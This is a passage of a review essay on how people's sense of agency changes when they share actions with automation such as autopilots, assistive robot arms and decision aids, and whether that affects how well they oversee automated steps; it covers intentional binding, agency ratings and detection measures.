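# Sense of agency in joint human-AI action and its effect on human oversight of automated steps

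## What the sense of agency is and how it is measured

The sense of agency is the experience of causing an action and, through it, an event in the world. A person who flips a light switch has it, mostly without noticing. The case is less clear when the person tells a voice assistant to turn off the lights. The person chose the outcome and gave the order, but the software worked out which lamps the order referred to and switched them off. If the hall light also goes out, it is hard to say whether the person did that, and they might not notice unless they were standing in the hall.

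These questions rest on two claims about people who share work with machines. The first is that sharing an action with a machine lowers the sense of agency. The second is that people who feel less agency are worse at oversight, which means monitoring, checking and, where needed, correcting or stopping the machine's steps. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. For example, a pilot might feel that a course change was entirely the autopilot's doing and still watch the instruments closely, while another might feel fully in command but miss a fault because she was busy with the radio. Each claim therefore needs its own measurements, and both agency and careful checking are hard to measure.

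### Feeling, judgement and some neighbouring ideas

Part of the difficulty is that the experience is faint. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes it as "phenomenologically thin", meaning that people are barely aware of any experience of acting, whereas what they see is vivid and stable. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, add that people tend to notice the experience when it weakens because an action did not go as they expected, such as when a key types the wrong letter.

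Researchers usually follow Synofzik and colleagues (2008) in dividing the sense of agency into a feeling and a judgement. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, describe the feeling of agency as an immediate, unreflective background sense of being the one who acts. The judgement of agency is the explicit verdict that "I did that" or "someone else did". A person using the voice assistant might have almost no feeling of having switched off the lamps and yet judge, when asked, that they did it.

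Limerick and colleagues favour the view that people's sense of agency combines two kinds of cue, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time. The first kind comes from the system that controls movement, which predicts the result of each movement and compares it with what happens. The second is outside information from which people infer agency, such as who was in a position to act. Earlier theories traced the sense of agency to one source or the other, which Limerick and colleagues call a false dichotomy. If this view is right, a person who hands a step to a machine loses the motor signals for that step and has only the outside cues left. The feeling of agency could then weaken while the judgement of agency stays the same.

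Cues can also mislead. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which a participant in a smock kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter, standing behind, reached forward through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly when they heard instructions announcing each movement in advance. Psychologists call this vicarious agency, a sense of agency over an action that someone or something else performed. People can also make the opposite error. In a study by Farrer and colleagues that Limerick and colleagues review, people moved a cursor with a joystick and attributed its movement to another agent once its path deviated by more than about 50 degrees. The sense of agency is therefore evidence of how a person experiences an action, but poor evidence of who caused it.

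It also differs from responsibility, which concerns who has to answer for an outcome. Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Sense of agency in joint action*, treat the sense of agency as a necessary condition of personal liability. That seems too strong, since employers are legally liable for many acts they never felt themselves perform. It is easier to accept that people who feel they caused something are more willing to take responsibility for it. However, *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cautions that it is unclear how indirect measures of agency relate to responsibility as a social matter.

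Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is "mine", and researchers measure it with separate scales. Someone can feel that a report is theirs although software drafted most of it, or cause a mess and disown it. Trust is the expectation that the machine will do its part well, and a person can have it with or without feeling any agency.

People may check a machine too little because it is usually right and they trust it, which human-factors researchers call automation complacency. They may also put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, which is called social loafing. Neither explanation requires a change in how much agency a person feels, so an experimenter who finds poor checking when people work with a machine has to rule out both before attributing it to a weak sense of agency.

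### Agency ratings

Researchers can measure the judgement of agency directly by asking participants about it. A typical question is "How much control did you feel over the outcome?", with answers from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). According to Didion and colleagues, researchers commonly ask whether participants experienced agency, felt in control or caused the outcome, mostly on graded scales and sometimes with a plain yes or no. Participants always answer after the action and its result. Le Besnerais and colleagues report that in joint tasks, researchers either ask each person to rate their own contribution or control, or use a scale that runs from shared to independent control.

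The same person can answer "Did you cause it?" and "Did you feel in control of it?" differently about the same event. The person with the voice assistant, for example, caused the hall light to go out but was hardly in control of it. Studies that use different questions may therefore report different results without contradicting each other.

Reasoning can also influence ratings. A participant who knows that she had the larger role can infer that she should give a high rating, whatever she felt. Le Besnerais and colleagues note that ratings in joint tasks match people's roles and the physical force they exert, and that ratings of control can be inflated when two partners have complementary roles. This is acceptable when measuring judgements of agency, which are supposed to draw on such knowledge, but it is a problem when measuring the feeling of agency. Psychologists therefore looked for a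 way to measure that feeling without mentioning agency to participants.

### Intentional binding and the two ways to measure it

The most common indirect measure is based on intentional binding. When people press a key and a tone follows shortly after, they tend to perceive the two as closer together in time than they were. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) reported and named this effect in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*.

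They measured it with a Libet clock, a clock face on a computer screen with a single hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. The participant watches the hand, presses a key whenever they like, and afterwards reports where the hand stood at the moment of the press. In other blocks of trials the participant hears a tone and reports where the hand stood at the tone. These single-event blocks supply the baseline, because everyone misjudges such moments a little. Then come the blocks that matter, in which each press sets off a tone 250 milliseconds (ms) later and the participant reports the time of one event or the other. The calculation has three steps:

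judgement error = judged time − actual time

shift = mean error when press and tone occur together − mean error when the event occurs alone

binding = shift of the press − shift of the tone

In an invented example, a participant judges a press alone 5 ms too late on average and a press followed by a tone 30 ms too late, so the judged time of the press shifts by +25 ms, towards the tone. She judges a tone alone 10 ms too late but a tone after her own press 35 ms too early, a shift of −45 ms, towards the press. Her binding is 25 − (−45) = 70 ms, which means the two events seemed 70 ms closer together than expected from her baseline errors.

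The nine participants in the first experiment by Haggard and colleagues gave real numbers of that kind. In one of two comparison conditions, a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex made the participant's hand twitch involuntarily before the tone. In the other, the magnetic coil clicked over a part of the brain where it caused no movement.

| First event | Shift of first event | Shift of tone | Change in perceived interval |
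|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | +15 ms | −46 ms | 61 ms shorter |
| Involuntary twitch | −27 ms | +31 ms | 58 ms longer |
| Click, no movement | −7 ms | −8 ms | 1 ms shorter |

Participants perceived voluntary movements and their effects as closer together in time, and involuntary movements and their effects as further apart. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific process that links intentional actions to their effects. They thought the greater separation for involuntary movements might be a sign that people disown those movements. The pattern was striking, but the study had very few participants.

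In their second experiment, with twelve students, the effect weakened when the delay was longer or unpredictable. With a fixed delay of 250 ms, the perceived time of the tone shifted 97 ms towards the press. The shift was 35 ms at a delay of 450 ms and 11 ms at 650 ms. When the three delays came in random order, the shift fell to 32 ms at 250 ms and disappeared at the longer delays. Limerick and colleagues therefore recommend binding as a measure for interactions that take less than a second, though they cite work suggesting that it may also occur over longer spans. Many tasks that people now delegate to software take minutes, and it is not obvious how to apply a measure based on delays of a quarter of a second to them.

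The other method, interval estimation, does not use the clock. The participant presses a key, hears a tone and estimates how many milliseconds passed between the two.

estimation error = estimated interval − actual interval

Some people underestimate every delay, so a single error is little evidence of binding, and researchers compare errors between conditions instead. Suppose the delay is 400 ms, and the invented participant estimates 330 ms when she pressed the key and 390 ms when a computer produced the first event. Her errors are −70 and −10 ms, and the difference of 60 ms is the binding.

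Didion and colleagues note that the clock method measures the shift of the action and the shift of the effect separately, but it takes a long time to administer and occupies the eyes, which makes it awkward in tasks that require looking at something else. Interval estimation gives only one number for the whole interval, but it is quicker and suits complicated tasks, which is why many experiments with realistic interfaces use it.

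Ivanof (2021) found in a doctoral thesis that the amount of binding measured with the clock method depends on the clock's speed and radius and on the instructions about when to act. In the interval estimation method, participants' estimates drift towards the middle of the range they have recently experienced, which can hide real compression. The two methods also may not measure the same thing. *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) cites a study by Siebertz and Jansen (2022) in which the two measures of binding were uncorrelated.

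### What binding is a measure of

Someone who presses a key and then hears a tone differs in several ways from someone who hears two tones in a row. The person pressing the key intends to act, feels her finger move, knows when the first event will come because she decides it, and believes that it causes the second. Any of these differences might make the two events seem closer together in time, an effect called binding. But binding would measure agency in the sense that most users of the method want only if the intention produced it.

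Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, tested the role of causation. Participants tried to press a button exactly when they expected a light to flash. In one condition they triggered the flash themselves with another button, in a second a free-standing machine pressed that button, and in a third an unrelated signal light came on first. The delays were the same in all three. In the first experiment, with 46 people, participants responded about 27 ms before the flash when they caused it, 36 ms before it when the machine did, and 6 ms after it when there was only a signal. The difference between self and machine was not statistically significant, and a second experiment with 40 people gave the same overall result. Buehner concluded that people bind effects to causes of any kind, and that intentional binding is a special case of this.

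The reasoning behind this goes back to Hume. Events close in time are more likely to be cause and effect, so if a person already believes that one event caused the other, and their sense of time is noisy, it is reasonable for them to perceive the two as closer together. Hoerl et al. (2020) also discuss binding as an effect of causal belief on perception. The account needs causation in any case, because Buehner and Humphreys (2009) found that an intentional action without a causal link to the later event produced no binding.

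Predictability is the other possible explanation for the difference in binding between voluntary and involuntary movements. People can predict a key press they choose to make but not a hand twitch caused by a magnetic pulse, so the original comparison mixed intention with predictability. When Kirsch and colleagues (2019) used the clock and let participants predict both kinds of movement, the difference disappeared.

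Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, tried to control for all the confounds at once, using interval estimation. Their 2023 preprint describes three conditions. In the active condition, participants pressed a key when they liked. In the passive condition, an experimenter wearing a glove pushed the participant's finger onto the key at roughly the moment when people tend to press for themselves. In the external condition, two events occurred in sequence without any movement. In every condition, a cross on the screen vanished before the first event so that participants could anticipate it. The delay between the two events was 150, 450 or 750 ms. If intention shortens perceived time, estimates should be lower in the active condition than in the passive one.

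When the effect was a tone, 43 participants estimated the interval at 287 ms on average in the active condition, 303 ms in the passive and 336 ms in the external. When it was a light bulb in virtual reality, another 43 estimated 245, 238 and 274 ms. Kong and colleagues assessed the differences with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They took a factor above 3 as substantial evidence for an effect and one below one third as substantial evidence against it. The comparison of active with passive movement gave a factor of 0.15 with the light bulb, which is substantial evidence against an effect of intention, and an inconclusive 0.82 with the tone. In both experiments, estimates were shorter for active movement than for two external events. The results therefore show an effect of moving the finger but no detectable effect of intending to move it.

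The paper's title claims more than its tone experiment shows, and most binding studies use tones. Kong and colleagues had not preregistered the study, and they enlarged the first sample after the initial 24 people showed no difference. A technical error also altered the timing of the external condition for 12 participants in that experiment. Without them, the Bayes factor for active against passive movement drops to 0.22, which is evidence against an effect. The passive condition also involved an intention, the experimenter's, so the study tests whether a person's own intention adds anything, which is at least the right question for a measure of agency.

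Wiesing and Zimmermann, by contrast, conclude that intention drives binding. They repeated a virtual-reality study by Suzuki and colleagues (2019), who had found equal compression whether people pressed a button or watched a virtual hand press it. In three new experiments, each with 26 participants, people gave shorter estimates when they pressed the button themselves. The estimates were 271 against 335 ms in the first experiment, 315 against 351 ms in the second, and 378 against 410 ms in the third. Wiesing and Zimmermann had expected the drift of estimates towards the middle to explain the earlier null result, but their own check did not support this. They tentatively suggest less precise hand tracking as an explanation.

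That conclusion follows less directly than they suggest, because participants who watched the virtual hand did not move. The comparison therefore changes both intention and bodily movement. Kong and colleagues found that movement matters, so both sets of results could be correct.

Shiloh, White and Buehner (2017), from Buehner's own laboratory, take a middle position. In *The Role of Causality in Temporal Binding*, they had participants raise a paddle to let a laser beam through to a sensor, watch a rotating wheel let it through, or watch two lights with no causal link. Participants then reproduced the interval between the two events by holding down a mouse button. The 26 people in the analysis reproduced 380 ms on average after raising the paddle, 407 ms with the wheel and 501 ms with the unrelated lights. Shiloh and colleagues interpret this as causal binding with an "intentional boost",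 but the support is modest. Their Bayesian analysis favoured the boost over a purely intentional account by about two to one, and the conventional test found no significant difference between the wheel and the unrelated lights.

The conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports that 15 of 35 people in a pilot study, and 11 of 20 in a public dataset, had average shifts in the direction opposite to binding for either the action or its effect, although both groups showed the usual binding on average. The measure may therefore be adequate for comparing conditions, but it is a weak basis for saying that one operator feels less agency than another.

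Binding can still be used to measure the sense of agency, but only if experiments hold other possible causes constant. If binding drops when a computer takes over a button press, the person may feel less agency. But the drop may also occur because the person is no longer moving, no longer knows when the press will come, or doubts that the press caused the tone. The same applies to studies in which two people, or a person and a computer, share the press.

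### How well binding and ratings agree

In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) tested whether binding and ratings are related in the same people, as one might at least loosely expect if binding reflects the feeling of agency and ratings reflect the judgement. Participants either triggered tones with key presses or listened to tones that a computer triggered. Dewey and Knoblich also measured sensory attenuation, the tendency to perceive the effects of one's own actions as weaker (a tone seems a little quieter to the person who caused it). Binding and attenuation both appeared, as in earlier work, but they did not correlate significantly with each other, and neither correlated with the ratings.

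*Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* also treats direct and indirect measures as products of separate mechanisms, and cites further studies that found no significant correlation between them. In *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012) used a method from research on learning to test whether the implicit and explicit aspects can be separated, and found that they can.

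The missing correlation may be due to noise, because two unreliable measures will correlate poorly across people even when both respond to the same thing. Changing the situation and checking whether both measures change with it is more informative. Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019), in *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, used a virtual hand that followed the participant's movements more or less consistently. In a pilot study, greater consistency raised both binding and ratings. They then had people experience perfect or zero consistency before a test at 50 per cent. After a short break, both measures of agency were lower in people who had experienced perfect consistency than in those who had experienced none. Without the break, the ratings showed the opposite pattern, but binding did not.

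The measures sometimes change together and sometimes do not, and *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* reports that whether they concern the same experience is still under discussion. When a study reports a fall in "the sense of agency", readers therefore need to know which measure fell. A fall in binding with steady ratings is a different finding from a fall in both, and it is far from obvious which measure should matter more for how carefully someone checks automated steps.

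### Measuring how carefully people check

The most direct measure of checking is the number of errors that people find. An experimenter plants a known number of faults and computes the detection rate, which is faults found divided by faults present. False alarms have to count as well, because a person who flags everything will catch every fault. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this problem, combines the two:

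d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, and a d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. For example, an inspector who flags 90 per cent of the faulty parts and 90 per cent of the sound ones has a d′ of zero despite a high detection rate.

Error detection is hard to measure when the machine rarely fails. If it fails once in a session, each participant contributes only one hit or miss, so the experimenter needs many participants to see a difference. Adding faults would provide more data, but participants would then learn that the machine is unreliable and check it more carefully, which would change the behaviour under study.

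Researchers therefore also measure effort. They record how long a person spends on each item before accepting it, or the area of an image the person looks at or uncovers. Some record brain responses with electrodes on the scalp. One such response is the feedback-related negativity, a dip in voltage a few hundred milliseconds after a person learns how something turned out. Researchers interpret this dip as a sign of outcome monitoring, the attention a person gives to the results of an action. These measures yield data on every trial, including those on which the machine was right.

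More effort at checking does not always mean better detection of faults. A person can look at a fault while thinking about something else, and the record will still show that they searched that place. They can also study a machine's output line by line and accept a mistake because it looks plausible or because they lack the knowledge to recognise it. Conversely, an expert may need only ten seconds to check what takes a novice two minutes, and people can halve their effort without missing anything if the faults are obvious. Time is especially hard to interpret, since a long pause may mean close reading, confusion or a glance at the phone. Brain responses are even less directly related to detection. A small dip after feedback may mean that the person was not attending, or only that they expected the result, and a large dip does not guarantee that they will act on the feedback.

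The claim that weaker agency makes checking worse should ultimately be judged by how many faults people detect, with effort as an intermediate step. A study in which people search less when working with a machine but catch just as many faults shows a change in effort, which might or might not lead them to miss more of the harder faults. The most convincing test would vary how much agency people feel, keep the machine's reliability fixed, and measure agency, effort and detection in the same people.

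## Supervising an aircraft autopilot

Pilots can fly a course change by hand, leave it to the autopilot, or share the work with it in several ways. This makes an autopilot convenient for testing whether people feel less agency as a machine takes over more of an action. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) ran what later researchers treat as the pioneering experiment, reported in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. They used a flight simulator and thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA who had no particular expertise in flying.

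### The conflict-avoidance task

Each participant watched their aircraft follow a planned route on a navigation display. In every trial, another aircraft appeared on the route, marked with a red circle. Avoiding it took three steps: deciding on a new heading, setting that heading with a scroll wheel on the autopilot's screen, and pressing a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirmed the engagement. A message 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms later showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict.

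The simulator detected the conflict at all four levels of automation. The levels differed in who did the rest.

| Level of automation | Decides the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Full automatic control | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

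At the second level, the display showed a heading that would avoid the other aircraft, and the participant only had to dial it in and engage it. At the third level, the autopilot chose and set up the manoeuvre and the participant only pressed the button to engage it, while at the fourth level the participant just watched.

Participants completed nine trials at each level, three with each delay, and went through the levels in random order. After every trial, they estimated the time between the engagement and the message on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds (the interval estimation method). After each set of nine trials, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 (no causal involvement) to 3 (strong causal involvement).

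### Whether agency fell steadily

Both measures changed as a loss of agency would predict. With each step up in automation, the estimated intervals became longer, which Berberian and colleagues interpret as weaker binding, and the ratings fell. All these differences were statistically significant. Partial eta squared, the share of variation associated with one factor after setting the others aside, was large for both the interval estimates (0.69) and the ratings (0.79). The effect on interval estimates looks more modest in seconds. A companion review by Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012), *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, plots the average estimates for all four levels between 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, while the true delays averaged 1.5 seconds.

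Agency therefore fell with each increase in automation in this task. It is harder to say whether it fell evenly, because the four levels are ordered but have no common unit. Nobody knows whether losing the decision should count for as much as losing the scroll wheel.

The ratings are easy to explain because participants knew how much they had done. The interval estimates are more interesting, but the fourth level is a poor comparison. Participants at that level did not press anything and judged the time from the green light instead. The lack of a movement they could time themselves might have been enough to weaken binding.

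At the other three levels, however, participants pressed the same button and judged the same interval. Their estimates still lengthened as the autopilot took over the deciding and then the setting, so the button press itself cannot explain the change. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and planning an action contribute to the experience of control, in addition to any comparison between the intended and actual results.

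Other work supports the idea that choosing matters. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes an experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives to choose from, and the least when they had only one option. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, users who had programmed a robot themselves largely kept their sense of agency even though the robot then acted autonomously, perhaps because they had made their decisions in advance. They still wanted more control when the stakes were high, such as when the robot prepared a snack for a child with allergies.

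Even so, the autopilot experiment does not isolate the effect of choice. A participant who works out and dials in a heading is busier than one who only presses a button, and so may pay less attention to the passing of time and be less sure that the manoeuvre will work. Berberian and colleagues do not report how often manoeuvres succeeded at each level of automation, so differences in success could also have affected the results.

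They also report that, within each participant, estimates and ratings correlated at −0.84 on average across the four levels. The studies that found no correlation between binding and ratings compared people with one another, whereas here automation changed both measures in the same person. The estimates would have correlated about as well with the number of steps the participant performed. The correlation shows that both measures respond to automation, but they could do so for different reasons.

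Automation significantly lengthened estimates at delays of 1,500 and 2,250 ms, but not at 750 ms. Haggard and colleagues found almost the reverse pattern with the clock method. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a "window of opportunity" that varies with the task and with the delays people have experienced in it. A simpler possibility is that automation lengthens estimates in proportion to the delay. An increase of 10 per cent would add 225 ms at the longest delay but only 75 ms at the shortest. The experiment could easily have missed the smaller change, because it had thirteen participants who each gave three estimates for each combination of delay and automation level.

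### Falling out of the loop

Human-factors researchers describe operators as "out of the loop" when automation has distanced them so far from a task that they struggle to take over if the automation fails. The review by Berberian and colleagues lists the usual explanations: operators become less vigilant during long uneventful periods, become complacent, and lose situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next.

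The review proposes the loss of a sense of agency as a more basic cause. It argues that pilots feel less in control because automatic equipment monitors and controls the aircraft while giving the crew few signs of what it is doing. Pilots of highly automated aircraft also report more trouble understanding and anticipating what the aircraft will do, and the review assumes that this loss of awareness comes from the loss of agency. If so, a display that restored the feeling of control would also make pilots better at taking over.

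The simulator results fit the first part of this argument, that automation lowers agency, but they do not test the rest. The task never required participants to take over from a failing autopilot, and Berberian and colleagues did not measure how closely participants watched it. Both 2012 papers say so fairly openly and name the link between agency and performance as the next question to study.

Another explanation also fits these facts. Automation may lower agency and impair takeovers separately, because it leaves operators without information that both depend on. A pilot who does not know which heading the autopilot has selected will probably feel less in control, and she will also be slow to correct a wrong one. Restoring her feeling of control would not tell her the heading. Accidents cannot settle which explanation is right either. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*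 (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as cases where operators may have been unable to regain control after equipment failed. But nobody measured the operators' sense of agency at the time, and proponents of every other explanation of the out-of-the-loop problem cite the same kind of case.

### A task in which help raised agency

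Ueda and colleagues found a different curve in a task that kept participants' hands on the controls throughout. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side and changed width. The computer reduced their error by a fixed percentage, so at 90 per cent automation a cursor that would have been 100 pixels off centre appeared only 10 pixels off. At full automation the cursor followed the centre perfectly however participants moved the joystick, but it vanished if they stopped moving for more than a second.

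Participants did not know that the computer was helping. After each trial, they rated how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had performed, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Two experiments, with 30 people each, covered different levels of automation.

| Automation | Control rating compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 33% | Higher |
| 66%, 80%, 85%, 90% | No significant difference |
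| 95%, full | Lower |

Participants' ratings of their sense of agency rose with a little automation, were about the same as without automation when there was much more, and dropped when almost none of their own tracking remained. These ratings support a more modest description than Ueda and colleagues' summary, which is that sense of agency increases with automation and begins to decline above 90 per cent. Unlike the agency ratings, ratings of performance were higher at every level of automation than without it, and were highest at full automation.

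Ueda and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. People take credit for good performance, so they feel in control of a cursor that stays on target. They also compare the cursor's path with the one their own movements should have produced, and a large mismatch suggests that something else is steering. When the computer helps only a little, the mismatch is too small to be sure of, so good performance counts for more, but near full automation the mismatch is too large to overlook. In the first experiment, Ueda and colleagues also had the computer work against participants. When it increased their error by 66 per cent, they rated their control lower than in unaided tracking, as one would expect if people judge their control partly by results.

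Ueda and colleagues cite two earlier studies that make participants' ignorance of the help a less likely explanation for why it did not lower their ratings. In Wen and colleagues (2015), people used two keys to steer a dot into a square, and the computer prevented the dot from moving away from its goal. They performed better and felt more control than when every key press took effect. Inoue and colleagues (2017) found the same increase when participants knew about the assistance.

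Ueda and colleagues suggest that leaving operators a small contribution may be enough to maintain their sense of agency, and that this could help prevent the out-of-the-loop problem. Their recordings give a reason to doubt that it would help prevent the problem, because in the examples they print, the participant's own tracking strayed further from the target as automation increased. This makes sense, because someone who sees only a tenth of their error has little reason to correct the rest. At 90 per cent automation, people felt about as much control as they did unaided, but if the help had suddenly stopped, the cursor could have been well off target. A driver with strong steering assistance could be in a similar position.

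### A robot arm that shares the joystick

Continuous control does not always protect the sense of agency. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm towards an object with a joystick while the robot contributed its own commands. The system blended the two:

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

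With α at 0 the user steered alone, and with α at 1 the robot chose the direction. The robot always steered straight for the object. The user's joystick set the speed at every level of α, so the arm stayed still unless the user moved the stick.

Each participant answered four questions at each of five values of α: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The questions included whether they felt they were controlling the arm, and whether it moved as if it were obeying their will. All four ratings fell as α increased. The differences between 0 and 0.25 and between 0.75 and 1 were not significant, so most of the fall came in the middle of the range. The arm's path became shorter as the robot contributed more, and shorter paths went with lower average agency ratings (a correlation of 0.52).

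Collier and colleagues describe this as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. Because α influenced both performance and how much control people felt, the correlation does not mean that performing well makes people feel less in control. The statistical tests treat the 120 sets of answers as if they came from 120 people, when each participant supplied five. This makes the exact probabilities unreliable, but the fall in the ratings is large enough that it is probably real.

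Collier and colleagues propose using the "disagreement angle", the angle between the direction in which the user pushed and the direction in which the arm moved, to estimate part of the sense of agency while someone is using the robot. Suppose the user pushes forwards and the robot's command is equally strong but to the left. The disagreement angle is 18 degrees when α is 0.25, 45 degrees at 0.5, 72 degrees at 0.75 and 90 degrees at 1. Here, too, the largest changes come in the middle. In the experiment, larger average angles went with lower ratings, as expected if people notice the mismatch between what they commanded and what happened. But the study did not measure binding, so the angle's link to the immediate feeling of agency rests on theory.

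Lower agency did not make participants reject the help. In a second task they could set α themselves with a dial, which started at 0.5. In 54 per cent of trials the average setting was at or near 0.5, in 20 per cent it was around 1 (full assistance), and in only 5 per cent it was 0 (no assistance). Many people left the dial alone, so the middle setting is weak evidence of what they wanted. But more trials had an average setting near full assistance than at zero, even though full assistance had produced some of the lowest ratings of control.

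### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between the autopilot and the cursor seems to be the kind of control. An autopilot performs whole steps, and when it chooses the heading, the pilot contributes nothing to that choice. In the tracking task, people acted continuously and the computer only adjusted the result. When people act continuously, their movements keep roughly matching what they see, which could maintain the impression of control. However, participants using the robot arm also kept moving the joystick, and their ratings still fell well before full automation, so continuous control may help but cannot be sufficient.

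The visibility of the machine's contribution seems at least as important. In the tracking task, the computer steered toward the same point as the participant at every moment, so its help looked much like better aim. The robot arm moved toward the user's final goal but could take a different route, and the user could see it move in a direction they had not chosen. Collier and colleagues also explained the assistance to participants beforehand and asked them to compare its strength between trials, which must have drawn their attention to it. The result by Inoue and colleagues suggests that knowing about the help does not by itself remove its benefit, but looking out for the machine's influence might.

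The tasks also differed in how much credit participants could take. In the tracking task, they could see their performance improve from moment to moment. In the simulator, the only result was a message about whether the conflict was resolved, so there was little improvement to take credit for. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment here varied credit while holding the kind of control constant. The automation percentages are also not comparable across the tasks. Ninety per cent automation in the tracking task means ninety per cent less error while the person still does a full share of the moving, which is not equivalent to an autopilot doing nine tenths of a pilot's work.

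Cars combine several of these arrangements. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, interpret the autopilot results as evidence that automation weakens both people's perception of the causal link between an action and its effect and their attribution of the effect to themselves. This fits Buehner's view that binding is a response to causation. A driver who presses a button to approve an overtaking manoeuvre planned by the car might no longer perceive the press as causing the car to turn. Gentle lane-keeping assistance is more like the tracking task, and the driver could feel fully in control with it. If it pulled against the driver's steering, the case would resemble the robot arm.

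### Telling operators what the system will do next

If automation lowers operators' sense of agency partly because they cannot anticipate the machine, then announcing its next action might restore some of that sense. This idea has a basis in Wegner's theory, described in the review by Berberian and colleagues, that people feel they willed an action when a thought about it comes first, fits what then happens, and has no obvious rival as the cause. A message about the next manoeuvre can supply the thought in advance, but the operator still has an obvious rival cause in mind, because they know that the autopilot is flying.

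Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018), in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, tested such messages in two experiments with an aircraft supervision task. They report that the messages improved operators' performance and their acceptance of the system. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, describe the same results and add that operators' sense of agency also improved. Neither account claims that operators detected more automation failures.

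Even if they had, agency would not necessarily be the reason, because a message announcing a left turn also gives the operator something to check the aircraft's movement against. A stricter test would present the same information either shortly before or shortly after the manoeuvre. In Wegner's experiment with the borrowed arms, instructions increased the sense of agency only when they came before the movements. If the messages improved detection only when they came before the manoeuvre, that would give some support to an explanation based on agency, though operators who know about a turn in advance also have more time to prepare for it.

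An earlier experiment from ONERA gives the remedy less support. In a video game described in the review, participants shared control of a semi-automated robot and had 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the authority over it. Showing them the commands that the automation was sending made no difference to their feeling of control, which depended instead on their share of the authority and how well the task went. The task differed from aircraft supervision, so the result does not refute Le Goff and colleagues, but it suggests that announcements do not work in every setting.

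Designers can also raise operators' ratings of agency without telling them anything about the task. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) had participants press a key to brake a moving circle near a goal. The circle stopped automatically in 86 per cent of trials, whatever participants pressed, and they knew that this would happen in some trials. In half of the automatic trials, the circle flashed white when participants pressed the key, and they reported more agency over stopping it in those trials. The flash gave them no control over the circle and no information about whether the automatic braking was working properly. A higher rating is therefore weak evidence that an operator is better able to supervise.

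Vantrepotte and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, tested a more informative message that showed how confident the system was in its decision. Participants had to avoid an obstacle by going left or right. In some trials they chose the direction, and in others the system imposed it. When participants could see the system's confidence, they felt a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in the decision and performed better. They also judged the systems that gave this information more favourably. Their sense of agency was also stronger when the system imposed the direction, the opposite of the result in the flight simulator. Vantrepotte and colleagues attribute this to the lower mental effort of not having to decide.

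The 2023 follow-up varied how often the system was right. Its 34 analysed participants saw a cloud of moving dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. They still had to press the key when the system imposed a direction, so the movement stayed the same. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one with full automation in the simulator. Vantrepotte and colleagues measured agency only by binding. Binding was stronger when the system displayed its confidence, and it varied with the system's reliability only when confidence was displayed. Acceptance depended directly on reliability, and people preferred the systems that were right more often.

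This experiment came closer than the others to measuring whether people notice a machine's mistakes, because participants rated how far they agreed with each choice after it was imposed. But they could not refuse the choice, and on the difficult trials their own answers were right only about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. On those trials they had little basis for recognising an error, however much agency they felt.

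In the 2022 study, displaying the system's confidence strengthened participants' sense of agency, but they also reported investing less mental effort in the task. This should worry anyone who hopes to improve oversight by restoring agency. The reduced effort may have been sensible, since accurate confidence displays let people save their attention for doubtful cases. But if the system is confident when it is wrong, people who save their attention this way would leave the mistake unchecked.

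## Pressing a button with a person or with a computer

An autopilot takes over some of the pilot's steps, but when two people press a button together, each performs the whole movement. The uncertainty is about which of them caused the result. In two 2011 studies of this situation, Obhi and Hall concluded that people form a joint sense of agency with another person but not with a computer. Later experiments make that difference less certain, partly because their computer partners behaved so differently from one another.

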